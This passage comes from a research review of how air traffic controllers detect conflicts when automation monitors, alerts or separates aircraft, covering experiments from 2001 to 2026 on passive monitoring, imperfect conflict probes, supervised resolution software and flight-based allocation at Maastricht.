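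Under free flight, a real controller might also wait because acting early would often mean interfering with a flight that was about to turn anyway. The experiment left out this reason for waiting. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied the dilemma of when to step in by preparing controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work under the rules of a future system in which controllers handled only the exceptions. In such a system, a controller might notice a conflict four minutes ahead and still leave it to the pilots for the first two minutes.

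### Should controllers keep the authority?

Metzger and Parasuraman recommend that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft, with software to help them detect and resolve conflicts. They reason that denser traffic leaves less time to recover when something goes wrong, so slower detection by controllers reduces the margin of safety. The delay appeared in heavy traffic, which is a serious problem because free flight was supposed to make room for more aircraft.

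The recommendation is reasonable, but it goes beyond the experiment. The researchers measured how well controllers found conflicts, not how safely the whole system kept aircraft apart. Under free flight, the monitor would be a backup for pilots who usually resolve conflicts themselves. If pilots failed to resolve one conflict in ten and monitors missed 65 percent of those, 6.5 percent of all conflicts would get past both, compared with 65 percent for an active controller with the same miss rate and no backup.

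That calculation makes free flight look too safe compared with active control. Pilots would probably fail on the hardest conflicts, which monitors would also find late, so the two failures would not be independent. Active control also has backups, including collision warnings in the cockpit. Still, the calculation shows that a slower monitor doesn't automatically make free flight more dangerous. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to know how often pilots fail and how often a monitor who notices the failure can correct it in time.

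The argument for giving controllers better tools is stronger than the argument for keeping them in charge. Keeping them in charge might recover up to two minutes of warning on the conflicts they detect, but it would do little to reduce the number they miss, because they missed about as many when they were in charge. An aid that reliably pointed out conflicts could help them detect conflicts earlier and miss fewer.

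Metzger and Parasuraman also treat passive monitoring as equivalent to being out of the loop under a high level of automation, because both take decisions away from the controller. However, the controllers who monitored passively in their experiment had no automated system to trust or distrust, and never had to take over from one. The experiment gives a reason to expect similar delays when people supervise automation in busy conditions, but it did not test this.

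## Conflict alerts that sometimes fail, 2002 to 2014

In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft and get software to help them find conflicts. The merit of that advice depends on what happens when the software is wrong. Over the next decade, researchers shifted their attention from controllers who watch pilots toward controllers who use a conflict probe. Many of these controllers still issued clearances, but the probe did part of the conflict detection.

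### Alerts and silence

American en route controllers have two automatic warnings, Conflict Alert and Conflict Probe, both described in *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a Federal Aviation Administration report on how accurate a probe has to be. Conflict Alert uses each aircraft's current speed and heading to project its path two or three minutes ahead, and flashes the data blocks of any pair predicted to lose separation. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and cleared routes, and can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

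At the time, the probe's predictions appeared only on the screen of the data controller, the team member who handles flight plans and coordination, so the radar controller got no notice of them. A controller working a busy sector alone was likely to look at the data screen rarely or never.

People can depend on a warning system by acting when it alerts them, which psychologists call compliance, or by assuming that all is well when it doesn't, which they call reliance. A false alarm wastes the time of a controller who complies, but it is more dangerous for the system to miss a conflict, because a controller who relies on it has no reason to look for one.

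### Reliable and unreliable aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested both situations in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*. Experienced, fully qualified controllers worked simulated free-flight traffic with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. The lower workload was valuable in itself, because controllers' workload was already limiting how much traffic en route airspace could take, according to Metzger's doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001).

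In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were worse at detecting one conflict with the aid than without it. Thackray and Touchstone's students, who had no training as controllers, had also been slow to find the first conflict that their aid missed. Metzger and Parasuraman's participants were trained controllers, so experience does not seem to prevent the problem.

Reliance on the aid is the most likely explanation, but the aid might also have distracted controllers from the traffic by giving them something else to read. Either way, a result for one conflict is weak evidence of how much controllers' performance would drop on others.

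Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) compared different kinds of automation error in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*. Some aircraft in their simulation maneuvered freely and were not the controllers' responsibility. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. With an imperfect aid, their performance dropped significantly. Missed conflicts tended to do more harm than false alarms, but this trend was marginal.

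The controllers seem to have noticed the faults, since they felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect. Knowing that an aid is unreliable therefore doesn't fully protect people from its errors. Rovira and Parasuraman also tracked the controllers' eyes and found no differences in how they looked at the freely maneuvering aircraft. The controllers did not have to separate those aircraft, so this finding is weak evidence about reliance.

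Rovira and Parasuraman published another paper on imperfect automation in 2010. Rein and colleagues report the accuracy of the two aids in that paper and calculate how much each one helped certified controllers compared with manual work.

| | Aid that missed conflicts | Aid that gave false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts it alerted | 67% | 100% |
| Alerts that were correct | 100% | 75% |
| Overall reliability | 67% | 75% |
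| Effect on performance (d) | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The percentages are consistent with two aids that each made one error for every three conflicts. Given three conflicts, an aid that misses one is right 2 times out of 3, or 67 percent, while an aid that detects all three but also gives a false alarm is right 3 times out of 4, or 75 percent. The aid that gave false alarms has the higher percentage, but the two may have differed only in the kind of error they made.

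The effect size d is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. Values near 0.2 are small and values near 0.5 are moderate. The aid that gave false alarms produced a moderate, statistically significant improvement, while the aid that missed conflicts made almost no difference on average.

An average near zero can hide a large loss. Suppose controllers detect 80 percent of conflicts unaided and all of those that the aid points out. If it points out two in three and the overall rate is still 80 percent, they must be detecting only 40 percent of the rest:

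(100 + 100 + 40) ÷ 3 = 80

But the average would also stay the same if controllers had stopped trusting the aid and ignored it, which is a real possibility because they were confident working without it. To tell these explanations apart, we would need separate results for the conflicts the aid missed.

### How many conflicts go unnoticed

Relying on an aid can make controllers worse at finding the conflicts it misses but still reduce the total number that go unnoticed. Suppose the aid alerts the controller to 95 of a sector's 100 conflicts, the controller acts on every correct alert, and the other five conflicts are no harder to see than the rest.

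Without the aid, the controller notices 85 percent of conflicts, about the rate in moderate traffic in the 2001 experiment. The table also includes a controller who relies on the aid so much that they notice only 40 percent (an invented figure) of the conflicts it misses.

| Arrangement | Found by the aid | Found only by the controller | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 85 | 15 |
| Aid, and the controller searches as well as before | 95 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
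| Aid, and the controller partly relies on it | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Aid, and the controller stops searching | 95 | 0 | 5 |

A controller who relies partly on the aid misses 3 conflicts, four times the 0.75 missed by one who keeps searching. A controller who stops searching misses 5, which is still only a third as many as a careful controller with no aid. Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment is therefore no argument for removing the aid, because it shows a loss on a conflict where the aid was no help, and the overall effect depends on how often that happens.

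If the controller does not search for conflicts, the aid improves detection only if it catches a larger share of them than the controller would have caught without it. In this example, that means more than 85 percent. An aid that caught 80 percent would leave 20 conflicts unnoticed instead of 15.

In heavy traffic, relying on the aid adds few missed conflicts, because a controller who kept searching would still miss most of those the aid missed. Controllers in the 2001 experiment missed about 65 percent of conflicts when there were 17 aircraft. At that rate, 3.25 out of 100 conflicts go unnoticed with the aid if the controller keeps searching, and 5 if the controller stops.

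Two of the assumptions probably make the aid look better than it is. A probe that works from flight plans is most likely to miss a conflict when a pilot departs from the plan, which the controller may not expect either. If careful controllers notice only half of these conflicts, 2.5 go unnoticed instead of 0.75.

Controllers also don't act on every alert. If the partly reliant controller wrongly dismisses one correct alert in ten because so many others have been false, another 9.5 conflicts are missed. That brings the total to 12.5, not much better than the 15 missed with no aid. An aid with many false alarms can therefore lose most of its value even if it rarely misses a conflict.

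### How accurate is accurate enough?

Rein and colleagues looked for the point at which an imperfect aid starts to help. They combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies in which people worked with and without such an aid, on tasks ranging from baggage screening to flying a helicopter. More reliable aids helped more, and the straight line that best fitted the results was:

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

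An aid that is right more than 65 percent of the time should improve performance on average, since the effect is zero at that reliability. Wickens and Dixon had estimated this threshold at 70 percent in 2007 with a less formal method.

This threshold is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. It also depends on two studies from the same research group, the only ones that found people did worse with an aid. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a break-even point. The threshold concerns average performance, so an aid could be well above it and still make people worse at catching its misses.

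The reliability of a conflict probe is also hard to state, because it depends on how many safe pairs of aircraft count as correct decisions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs that come fairly near each other, 20 are conflicts. The probe alerts the controller to 19 of the 20 and gives 30 false alarms. It correctly gives no alert for the other 950 safe pairs.

Counting all 1,000 pairs gives the probe a reliability of (19 + 950) ÷ 1,000, or 97 percent, which is far above the threshold. Excluding the 950 safe pairs that triggered no alert lowers it to 19 ÷ (19 + 1 + 30), or 38 percent, which is far below the threshold. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the agency's own probe, which was above the upper end of their interval when they counted all the safe pairs without alerts and below the lower end when they counted none.

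Neither figure is obviously right. Getting no alert from a probe is useful to a controller when two aircraft will pass 7 miles apart, but not when they are 24 miles apart. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs to count.

Their report also suggests that outright misses are rare in practice. The agency's engineers had tested the probe on about 17,000 encounters, made by shifting the times of real flights through the Washington center's airspace. The probe completely missed so few conflicts that the engineers counted late alerts as misses instead.

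An aid that misses one conflict in three is therefore a poor model of a real probe. Controllers will rarely see a real probe fail, so they might trust it more than the participants in these experiments trusted theirs. A real probe would also typically fail by alerting late rather than by missing the conflict. If an alert comes only two minutes before separation is lost, a controller who has waited for it is in much the same position as a monitor who is slow to notice the conflict.

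### Attention on the second screen

Experiments with failing aids show whether people catch a particular error, but a probe could also affect the controller's general picture of the traffic while it is working properly. Willems and Heiney (2002) studied this in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*. Sixteen certified controllers from en route centers directed light and heavy traffic in an invented sector, working as both radar and data controllers. They had one of three sets of tools:

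- paper flight strips
- electronic strips that indicated conflicts
- a full conflict probe with trial planning, which lets a controller test a clearance for conflicts before issuing it

Willems and Heiney conclude that more automation lowered controllers' awareness and increased their workload. Yet when expert observers saw a difference between the conditions, they rated performance higher with more automation. Controllers apparently knew less about the traffic but handled it no worse. The flight-strip studies similarly found that better recall of the traffic did not always accompany better control.

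The loss of awareness was also uneven. The executive summary reports that awareness was lower with the limited tools than with either paper strips or full automation. It also reports lower awareness with full automation and heavy traffic, both on objective tests and in the controllers' own ratings of how well they knew about potential losses of separation. We would expect a steadier decline if each step of automation removed the controller a little further from the traffic.

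Eye tracking suggests another cause. As automation increased, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the new tool. In heavier traffic, they looked at the radar more. Willems and Heiney think the tools helped in light traffic, but that in heavy traffic the benefit no longer made up for the help radar controllers lost while data controllers were busy with the probe.

That problem concerns attention and how a team divides its work, so it differs from the out-of-the-loop problem. The controllers had never used the tool, which would have made it more distracting. Electronic strips also replaced paper ones at the same time as the conflict indications were introduced, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of automating detection.

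If the second screen causes the problem, moving the alerts to the radar display should help. *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) reports a later simulation in which the agency tried this. Eight controllers each worked a version of an Indianapolis sector alone for 12 runs of 50 minutes. The researchers had also planned to vary the alerts' reliability, but setup errors kept the key settings the same throughout. They based their main analysis on six of the 12 runs.

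The controllers used the probe only when its alerts appeared on the radar display. Showing the alerts there cut the average time they took to correct a poor altitude clearance by more than half, which shortens conflicts that controllers create themselves.

But the observers rated the controllers' awareness lower when the alerts were on the radar display, because controllers were reacting to the probe instead of detecting conflicts on their own. The observers could see the alerts, which weakens this evidence. If they treated a response to an alert as a sign of poor awareness, they were almost certain to give lower ratings. A controller might also respond to an alert quickly because it confirmed a conflict they already suspected.

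The simulation does not show how many conflicts the controllers would have missed if the probe had not alerted them, but it suggests that making alerts easier to see increases both their benefits and people's reliance on them.

### Automating one part of the task at a time

A conflict probe gathers information, works out which aircraft are in conflict and, in some versions, suggests what to do. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) automated these functions separately in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*. Their eight participants, whom they do not describe as controllers, guided aircraft to two airports in a simplified simulation. The participants also watched a gauge and corrected its pointer when it strayed.

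The automation was adaptive, meaning it switched on and off during the session. The researchers treated poor performance on the gauge as a sign of high workload, so the software turned the automation on when a participant did badly and returned manual control when the participant did well again. Each 30-minute session used one kind of automation, and the researchers compared how many aircraft landed safely while it was on and after it had switched off.

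| Part automated | What the software did | Landings while automated | Landings after return to manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Briefly showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination in turn | More | More |
| Analysis | Listed every aircraft's details and marked the pairs in conflict | Fewer | More |
| Decisions | Marked conflicts and recommended how to resolve them | More | Fewer |
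| Action | Took over aircraft near the airports | More | Fewer |

The results for decisions resemble the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants landed more aircraft while the software was advising them than when they had to manage alone. Perry and colleagues suggest that people needed time to return to their own way of working after following the software's recommendations.

The software stayed on longer in the decision sessions than in the others, and Perry and colleagues say this may be why so many aircraft landed while it was on. But every session lasted 30 minutes, so longer automated periods left less time for aircraft to land under manual control. Unless the researchers adjusted the manual counts for this, the shorter manual periods explain some of the drop in landings. The numbers of conflicts and collisions after the return to manual control are closer to what matters for safety, and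 they did not differ significantly between the kinds of automation.

While the automation was on, participants had more conflicts with the decision aid than with the analysis aid, even though both marked the conflicting pairs. Perry and colleagues think participants may have waited for the software to warn them before considering what to do. If so, the decision aid's advice about solutions made them slower to look for conflicts.

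The researchers also froze the simulation to test participants' awareness with a version of SAGAT. Participants knew the basic facts about the traffic best when the software only gathered information, even compared with fully manual control. They tended to understand the situation better in manual periods than in automated ones, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .062). As in the Jacksonville experiment, the analysis seems to treat every freeze as a separate observation, although the 240 freezes came from only eight people.

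The experiment had too few participants and too simple a task to show which parts of a controller's job are safe to automate. Its results fit those of the flight-strip studies and Endsley and Kiris's car navigation experiment, in which people coped well without clerical work but coped badly when they handed over decisions.

### Issuing clearances without looking for conflicts

The free-flight experiments took away the clearances and left the controller to search for conflicts. A conflict probe can do the reverse.

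Suppose a probe alerts a controller six minutes before Flights 12 and 80 would lose separation, and the controller turns Flight 80 out of the way. The radio calls would sound the same if the controller had found the conflict unaided. But a controller who has stopped comparing flights and now waits for alerts is a passive monitor of the detection task, even while still issuing every clearance. This difference becomes apparent only when the probe misses a conflict.

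Issuing clearances may even make this more likely. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete with it for attention. A controller talking to pilots in a busy sector is in that position. Someone whose only task is checking the probe might check it better, at least for a while.

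This is consistent with the 2001 experiment, in which active controllers reported conflicts earlier than monitors in heavy traffic. Those controllers had no probe, so they had to search for conflicts to do the rest of their job. Their advantage may have come from comparing aircraft whenever they assigned an altitude. If so, controllers who keep the authority to issue clearances will keep the advantage only if they still make those comparisons.

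With trial planning, controllers could easily stop comparing flights themselves. A controller who wants to clear Flight 80 to 33,000 feet can enter the altitude, see no warning and issue the clearance without thinking about Flight 12. The controller has still chosen the altitude and spoken to the pilot, which may be enough to maintain part of a mental picture of the traffic. None of these experiments compared such a controller with a passive monitor on a conflict that the probe had missed.

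## Supervising automation that separates aircraft, 2010 to 2026

A controller who uses a conflict probe still decides what to do about each conflict. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated more automated software, which finds a conflict, works out a solution and sends it straight to the aircraft by data link, a text connection between the ground and the cockpit. The researchers hoped the software would let a sector hold about twice as many aircraft as controllers handled at the time. In these simulations, the controller supervises the software.

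### How often a supervisor has to act

If the software is good, a supervisor rarely has to act. By Hoekstra's estimate, a sector with 12 aircraft would have about six conflicts an hour. Software that solved 98 percent of them would leave the controller about one conflict per eight-hour shift. Doubling the traffic to 24 aircraft would roughly quadruple the number of conflicts, because there would be twice as many aircraft and each would meet twice as many others, but the controller would still have only about one to solve every two hours. Mackworth's volunteers missed many signals even when they had 24 an hour.

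However, supervisors can find more to do than they have to. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) reports an August 2012 simulation in which five Federal Aviation Administration managers, all still certified on radar, each ran one high-altitude sector of the Cleveland center. They worked six 40-minute runs. Once traffic had built up, the narrowest sector averaged about 23 aircraft and two of the larger ones about 29.

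The software listed a conflict up to ten minutes before the loss of separation. At eight minutes, it could send a solution without asking the controller if the change to the flight stayed within set limits on delay, heading, altitude and speed. It left the controller to resolve conflicts that needed a bigger change. A separate last-resort function suggested a turn three minutes before the loss of separation and could send it at two minutes.

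Suppose Flights 12 and 80 appear on the list ten minutes before a predicted conflict. The controller has two minutes to deal with them before the software may turn Flight 80. A controller who wants more time can type a command that stops the software from sending conflict solutions to either aircraft.

Across the six runs, aircraft received 709 data-link messages that changed their route, altitude or speed. Of these, 558 concerned conflicts, and the software sent 288 of them on its own. Controllers sent 97 before the software had started work on the conflict, and took part in the other 173 after it had started. They also sent 151 messages to aircraft that were not in conflict.

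In total, controllers sent 248 messages on their own initiative, about one every five minutes over 20 hours of work (five controllers for four hours each). These supervisors were not passive in the way the 2001 monitors were, so anyone who applies the 2001 result to supervised automation needs to know how much the supervisor is doing.

### Active and passive supervisors

The five controllers used the same software in very different ways. Those in sectors 38 and 49 differed most.

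| | Sector 38 | Sector 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that the software sent alone | Lowest | Highest |
| Share that the controller sent before the software started | Highest | Lowest |
| Commands blocking the software | Most | Few |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 6 | Highest average, though still low | Never above 2 |
| Opinion of the software | Did not always trust its solutions | Every tool reduced workload or increased awareness |

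The last-resort function could only turn aircraft, although with a climbing aircraft it is often easier to stop the climb. Controllers in three of the sectors complained about this limitation, and the controller in sector 38 particularly disliked the function. Some of the activity in sector 38 was therefore an effort to intervene before the software made an awkward turn. A better last-resort function might have made this controller more passive.

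Both styles seem to have been safe. Cabrall and colleagues recorded only two losses of separation in the trial, and in both the aircraft stayed at least 4.5 miles apart. They traced one to a simulated pilot's failure to follow a clearance, and the other to a mistake in the traffic script that put two departing aircraft too close together.

But the trial did not test what harm the passive style might do. As long as the software works, a controller who has stopped looking at the traffic gets the same result as one who watches every aircraft. Their results would differ if the software failed to list Flights 12 and 80, but Cabrall and colleagues do not report staging any such failure. The closest evidence comes from the controller in sector 38, who reported having enough time for the hardest conflict only because they spotted it before the computer did. A supervisor would also need to spot a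 conflict unaided if the software missed it. However, this is one person's account of one conflict, and that person was already inclined to distrust the machine.

The controllers also stayed in the same sectors throughout, so their styles may reflect the traffic as much as the person. Aircraft took longer to cross sector 49 than any other, and few of them were climbing or descending, so leaving the work to the software may have been a sensible response to easy traffic. Cabrall and colleagues suggest moving controllers between sectors in a future study, which would show whether they keep the same style in a different sector.

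Sector 59 is a partial exception. Its controller was nearly as passive as the one in sector 49, despite having one of the highest numbers of conflicts and disapproving of several things the software did. The two sat together, away from the other controllers, and Cabrall and colleagues think one may have picked up the habit from the other. If passivity can spread this way, controllers in a center could become more passive than they would have chosen to be individually. The controller in sector 59 also predicted that "the hardest part will be to keep the controllers engaged."

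The five controllers had only a day of training and a day of recorded runs with this version of the software. Their confidence in its planning tools grew over the wider study, which started with less automation. There is no reason to think it had stopped growing by the last afternoon, so a controller who was still checking the software then might check it less after a year of using it.

### Solving conflicts that software has found

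Cabrall's controllers chose how much to do, but in two experiments at the same NASA laboratory in 2015, the researchers decided this for them. The March experiment, HACD, studied conflict detection. The May experiment, HACR, tested whether controllers become worse at resolving conflicts when software finds the conflicts for them.

Mercer, Gomez and colleagues describe the May experiment in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*. Eight retired en route controllers, with an average of almost 25 years' experience, each worked 20 runs. The runs covered five ways of dividing the tasks between controller and software, each at two traffic levels and for both 20 and 60 minutes. Traffic peaked at either 18 aircraft, the normal level, or 22.

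Mercer and colleagues compared two of the five divisions. In one, controllers looked for conflicts much as they would at work, and typed an entry when they believed they had found one. In the other, the radar display hid all the traffic until the software detected a conflict. All the aircraft then appeared, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict. When no conflicts remained, the display went blank again.

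The main measure was the time from detection to the first clearance. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues later analyzed the 60-minute runs separately and added measures of workload and awareness. The averages below combine the two traffic levels.

| Measure | Software found the conflicts | Controller found the conflicts |
|---|---|---|
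| Cleared within 30 seconds, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| Cleared within 30 seconds, 60-minute runs | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to clearance, all runs | 47 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Average time to clearance, 60-minute runs | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Correct answers about the traffic, 60-minute runs | 72% | 76% |
| Time to give a correct answer, 60-minute runs | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Workload from 1 to 6, 60-minute runs | 1.9 | 2.8 |

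In the first and third rows, controllers who found their own conflicts resolved more of them quickly but took longer on average. This can happen if they also left some conflicts for a long time. For example, a controller who resolves six conflicts in 20 seconds each and four in 100 seconds each averages 52 seconds, while one who resolves five in 25 seconds each and five in 69 seconds each has fewer quick resolutions but a lower average of 47 seconds.

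Screen recordings suggest that the long waits were often deliberate. Controllers who had been watching the traffic planned each clearance as part of a larger plan, and sometimes waited because a later clearance would work better. Those who had just been shown the traffic tended to resolve the immediate conflict and move on. A long resolution time can therefore be a sign of good control, so the average resolution time is a doubtful measure of performance.

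Mercer and colleagues concluded from the share of quick clearances that finding conflicts helps controllers resolve them. They noted that the advantage appeared at both traffic levels, and for aircraft in level flight (61 percent against 52) as well as for conflicts with a climbing or descending aircraft (43 percent against 36). But these comparisons divide the same conflicts in different ways, so their agreement adds less support than it might seem to.

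The advantage nearly disappeared in the 60-minute runs, remaining only in the heavier traffic, at 59 percent against 49. Controllers whose software found the conflicts were on average 23 seconds faster in these runs, the opposite of what Mercer and colleagues had expected. With eight people, that difference could be due to chance (p = .088). The difference in average times over all runs was not significant either.

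We can estimate the averages for the 20-minute runs from the other figures. If the overall averages give equal weight to short and long runs, then controllers who found their own conflicts took:

2 × 53 − 68 = 38 seconds in the short runs

The same calculation gives 49 seconds for controllers whose software found the conflicts. Controllers who found conflicts themselves therefore seem to have issued clearances faster than this group in short runs and more slowly in long runs. Mercer and colleagues suggest that controllers were more engaged in the short runs, and that doing everything by hand for an hour tired them.

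If that is right, the active controllers were the ones who suffered from the long watch. This doesn't contradict the evidence on vigilance, because the other controllers were not keeping watch. Their display was blank for part of the time, which gave them something like the rest periods that largely protected Mackworth's volunteers. A supervisor who has to keep looking in case the software misses a conflict would not get that rest.

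### The clock and the blank display

Timing also began at different points in the two conditions. Suppose a controller notices Flights 12 and 80, considers a turn for 15 seconds, types the entry, and gives the clearance 20 seconds later. The recorded time is 20 seconds because timing starts at the entry. If another controller sees the same pair appear on a blank display and needs the same 35 seconds, the recorded time is 35 seconds because timing starts when the pair appears. This difference may account for some of the advantage of finding one's own conflicts.

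The blank display caused other delays. Controllers normally keep moving the data blocks so that the text does not overlap, but they couldn't do this while the traffic was hidden. When the traffic reappeared, they sometimes had to separate overlapping blocks before they could read them.

The display may have made controllers faster in other ways. If a controller turned an aircraft and the conflict disappeared, the aircraft also disappeared from the display, and the controller had to bring the traffic back manually to see when to return the flight to its course. A few controllers found this cumbersome. Mercer and colleagues think it may have encouraged them to use altitude changes, which needed no follow-up.

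For safety, the time left before separation is lost matters more than the time since detection. Controllers who looked for conflicts themselves gave many clearances with less than 200 seconds left, whereas those who relied on the software gave very few. The software's early warning more than made up for any extra time these controllers needed to understand the traffic. In the 2001 experiment, by contrast, the passive role was associated with less warning.

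The effect on awareness was small. Controllers whose software found the conflicts took about a second longer to answer a question about the traffic correctly, a significant difference, but the two groups' accuracy, at 72 and 76 percent, did not differ significantly. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get half of them right, and both groups scored only about halfway between that and a perfect score.

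Later writers sometimes describe these results more firmly. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites Mercer's work for the claim that leaving detection to automation reduces situation awareness and leads to poorer solutions. A one-second delay with no clear loss of accuracy is weak evidence of reduced situation awareness. The evidence for poorer solutions is slightly stronger, but the blank display could have caused them even if losing the detection task did no harm.

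The workload results are clearer. Controllers reported significantly lower workload when software found the conflicts, at both traffic levels, and workload in the March experiment also fell as software did more. The controllers who monitored in Metzger and Parasuraman's study still had to search the traffic, and they reported no such reduction. Relieving controllers of the search seems to reduce their workload more than relieving them of issuing clearances.

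The May experiment is closer to a test of takeover than of monitoring. Each time the display lit up, a controller with no current picture of the traffic had to understand it and act, which took about 45 seconds on average. That is quick enough with six minutes left. If software handed Flights 12 and 80 back to the controller with two minutes left, a 45-second response would leave 75 seconds for the aircraft to move apart, and the controller would need something more drastic than a 20-degree turn. Controllers would presumably respond faster in that situation, since Mercer's usually had several minutes to act and sometimes had to wait for an aircraft to enter their sector before they could move it.

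In these runs, controllers could not detect a conflict that the software had missed, because the display would have been blank. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about whether supervisors notice such conflicts late.

### Giving whole flights to the machine

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have been working on a different division of labor with the Maastricht center, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and northwestern Germany. They give software every task for some flights, rather than one task for all flights, and the controller directs the rest as usual.

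De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that the usual approach has the machine and the person work in sequence. The software proposes a solution, and the controller then has to check it, which can take as long as thinking of one. As the software improves, the controller has less to do besides checking. Maastricht's planners seem wary of that outcome. In his slides, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx lists a stage in which operators monitor highly automated decisions, and says developers reach it without considering operators' needs enough.

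Dividing the flights should let controllers keep their skills, since they still find conflicts and issue clearances all day. But it reduces the traffic they have to think about by less than it appears. Suppose a sector has 20 aircraft and the controller gives ten to the software. Of the 190 possible pairs, 45 involve only the controller's aircraft, 45 only the software's, and 100 one of each. Unless the software handles the mixed pairs, the controller still has 145 to consider.

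In a mixed conflict, the controller is responsible for one aircraft, say Flight 12, and the software for the other, Flight 80. De Rooij and colleagues describe four ways to resolve it. The controller could move Flight 12, or hand it over to the software, which would then control both aircraft. The software could propose a solution for the controller to accept, or move Flight 80 without involving the controller. This last option saves the controller work but rules out any better solution that involves moving Flight 12. They also note that controllers may prefer to solve mixed conflicts themselves, because the software has no access to their plan for the sector.

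The choice of flights matters for the same reason. In the 2024 paper, six controllers tried an early version of the software in a simulator and mostly ignored its suggestions about which flights to hand over. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a doctoral thesis that brings the series together, de Rooij (2025) reports that the controllers often handed over a flight once it had passed the difficult part of its route. They were willing to hand over many flights if these were on direct routes and free of conflicts.

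This is cautious, but it may not save much effort. In the 1990s, researchers proposed setting aside problem-free flights, but the benefit was small because controllers already pay such flights little attention. The early software also could not turn aircraft, so controllers had good reason to keep any flight that might need a turn.

A later, more realistic simulation gave the software more abilities and compared assigning flights to it by traffic flow with assigning them by how much each flight interacted with others. Controllers preferred assignment by interaction, which also made the traffic slightly more efficient. De Rooij concluded that the software should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and follow the same agreements with neighboring centers, to reduce mixed conflicts. Both versions divided the flights between the controller and the software, so the comparison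 cannot show whether a controller who directs half the traffic detects conflicts sooner than one who supervises all of it.

### When one aircraft is the controller's and the other is not

Controllers issue no clearances to the flights assigned to software, and may stop monitoring them. In the early trial with six controllers, one missed a mixed conflict because the other aircraft came out of "a sea of automated aircraft", in de Rooij's words. That was a single case, but we would expect this kind of failure based on the 2001 experiment.

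De Rooij ran a follow-up experiment with ten Maastricht controllers, who had an average of 20 years' experience. They viewed still images of traffic while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each image first showed only the aircraft they controlled, in green. They said whether any were in conflict, then cleared them to new altitudes as needed. Next, one or two blue aircraft that they could not control appeared, bringing the total to between three and five, and the controllers judged the image again. Each of the 15 traffic situations appeared three times, rotated, mirrored or moved to other altitudes to disguise the repetition.

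The blue aircraft represented the worst case for a shared sector, in which the controller doesn't notice a flight handled by the software until it becomes a problem. Controllers took a median of 1.7 seconds to judge the new picture when one blue aircraft appeared and 3.4 seconds when two appeared. The total number of aircraft made little difference at this stage. The controllers had evidently dealt with their own aircraft already and went back only to those that the new ones affected.

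In one picture, a blue aircraft came head-on towards a green one, but they were at adjacent altitudes and would pass safely. Seven of the ten controllers never looked at the green aircraft again. They may have remembered its altitude or found the real conflict elsewhere first, since de Rooij had told them to answer as soon as they saw one.

The controllers spent longer looking at pairs that included a blue aircraft than at pairs of green ones. This fits the idea that conflicts with the software's flights take more effort to find. But the blue aircraft had only just appeared, and a new aircraft needs a longer look whoever controls it. In a real sector, the software's flight would usually have been on the display for several minutes. De Rooij also told the controllers that another controller was directing the blue aircraft, so the experiment could not measure any effect of trusting or distrusting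 a machine.

De Rooij also made a prediction central to Hopkin's argument. If people remember their own actions better, they should find a conflict faster when it involves an aircraft they have just cleared to a new altitude. Three of the pictures in which a blue aircraft blocked a level the controller had just assigned were among the quickest to judge. This fits the prediction, but too few pictures allowed the comparison, and de Rooij did not consider the prediction confirmed.

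The pictures were also much easier than a working sector. All the aircraft stood still, nobody called on the radio, and controllers answered within a few seconds. A delay of the kind found in 2001 builds up over minutes in moving traffic, while the controller attends to something else. A better test would use a full sector with scripted conflicts, some between two aircraft under the controller and others between one of the controller's aircraft and one under the software, and compare advance notification times for the two kinds.

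### What controllers use today

No controller yet supervises automation that separates aircraft. Existing tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (January 2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. Several of them work for NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control and trains its controllers, so they are in a good position to know.

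They name Maastricht's ARGOS project as the closest that anyone has come, and say it is not yet in operation. EUROCONTROL, which runs the center, also says in its *ARGOS Factsheet* that current aids only detect conflicts. The future system should propose the best solutions and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. Maastricht does send some data-link messages to cockpits automatically, according to the Avionews news item *Eurocontrol*, but that is different from letting software decide how to keep two aircraft apart.

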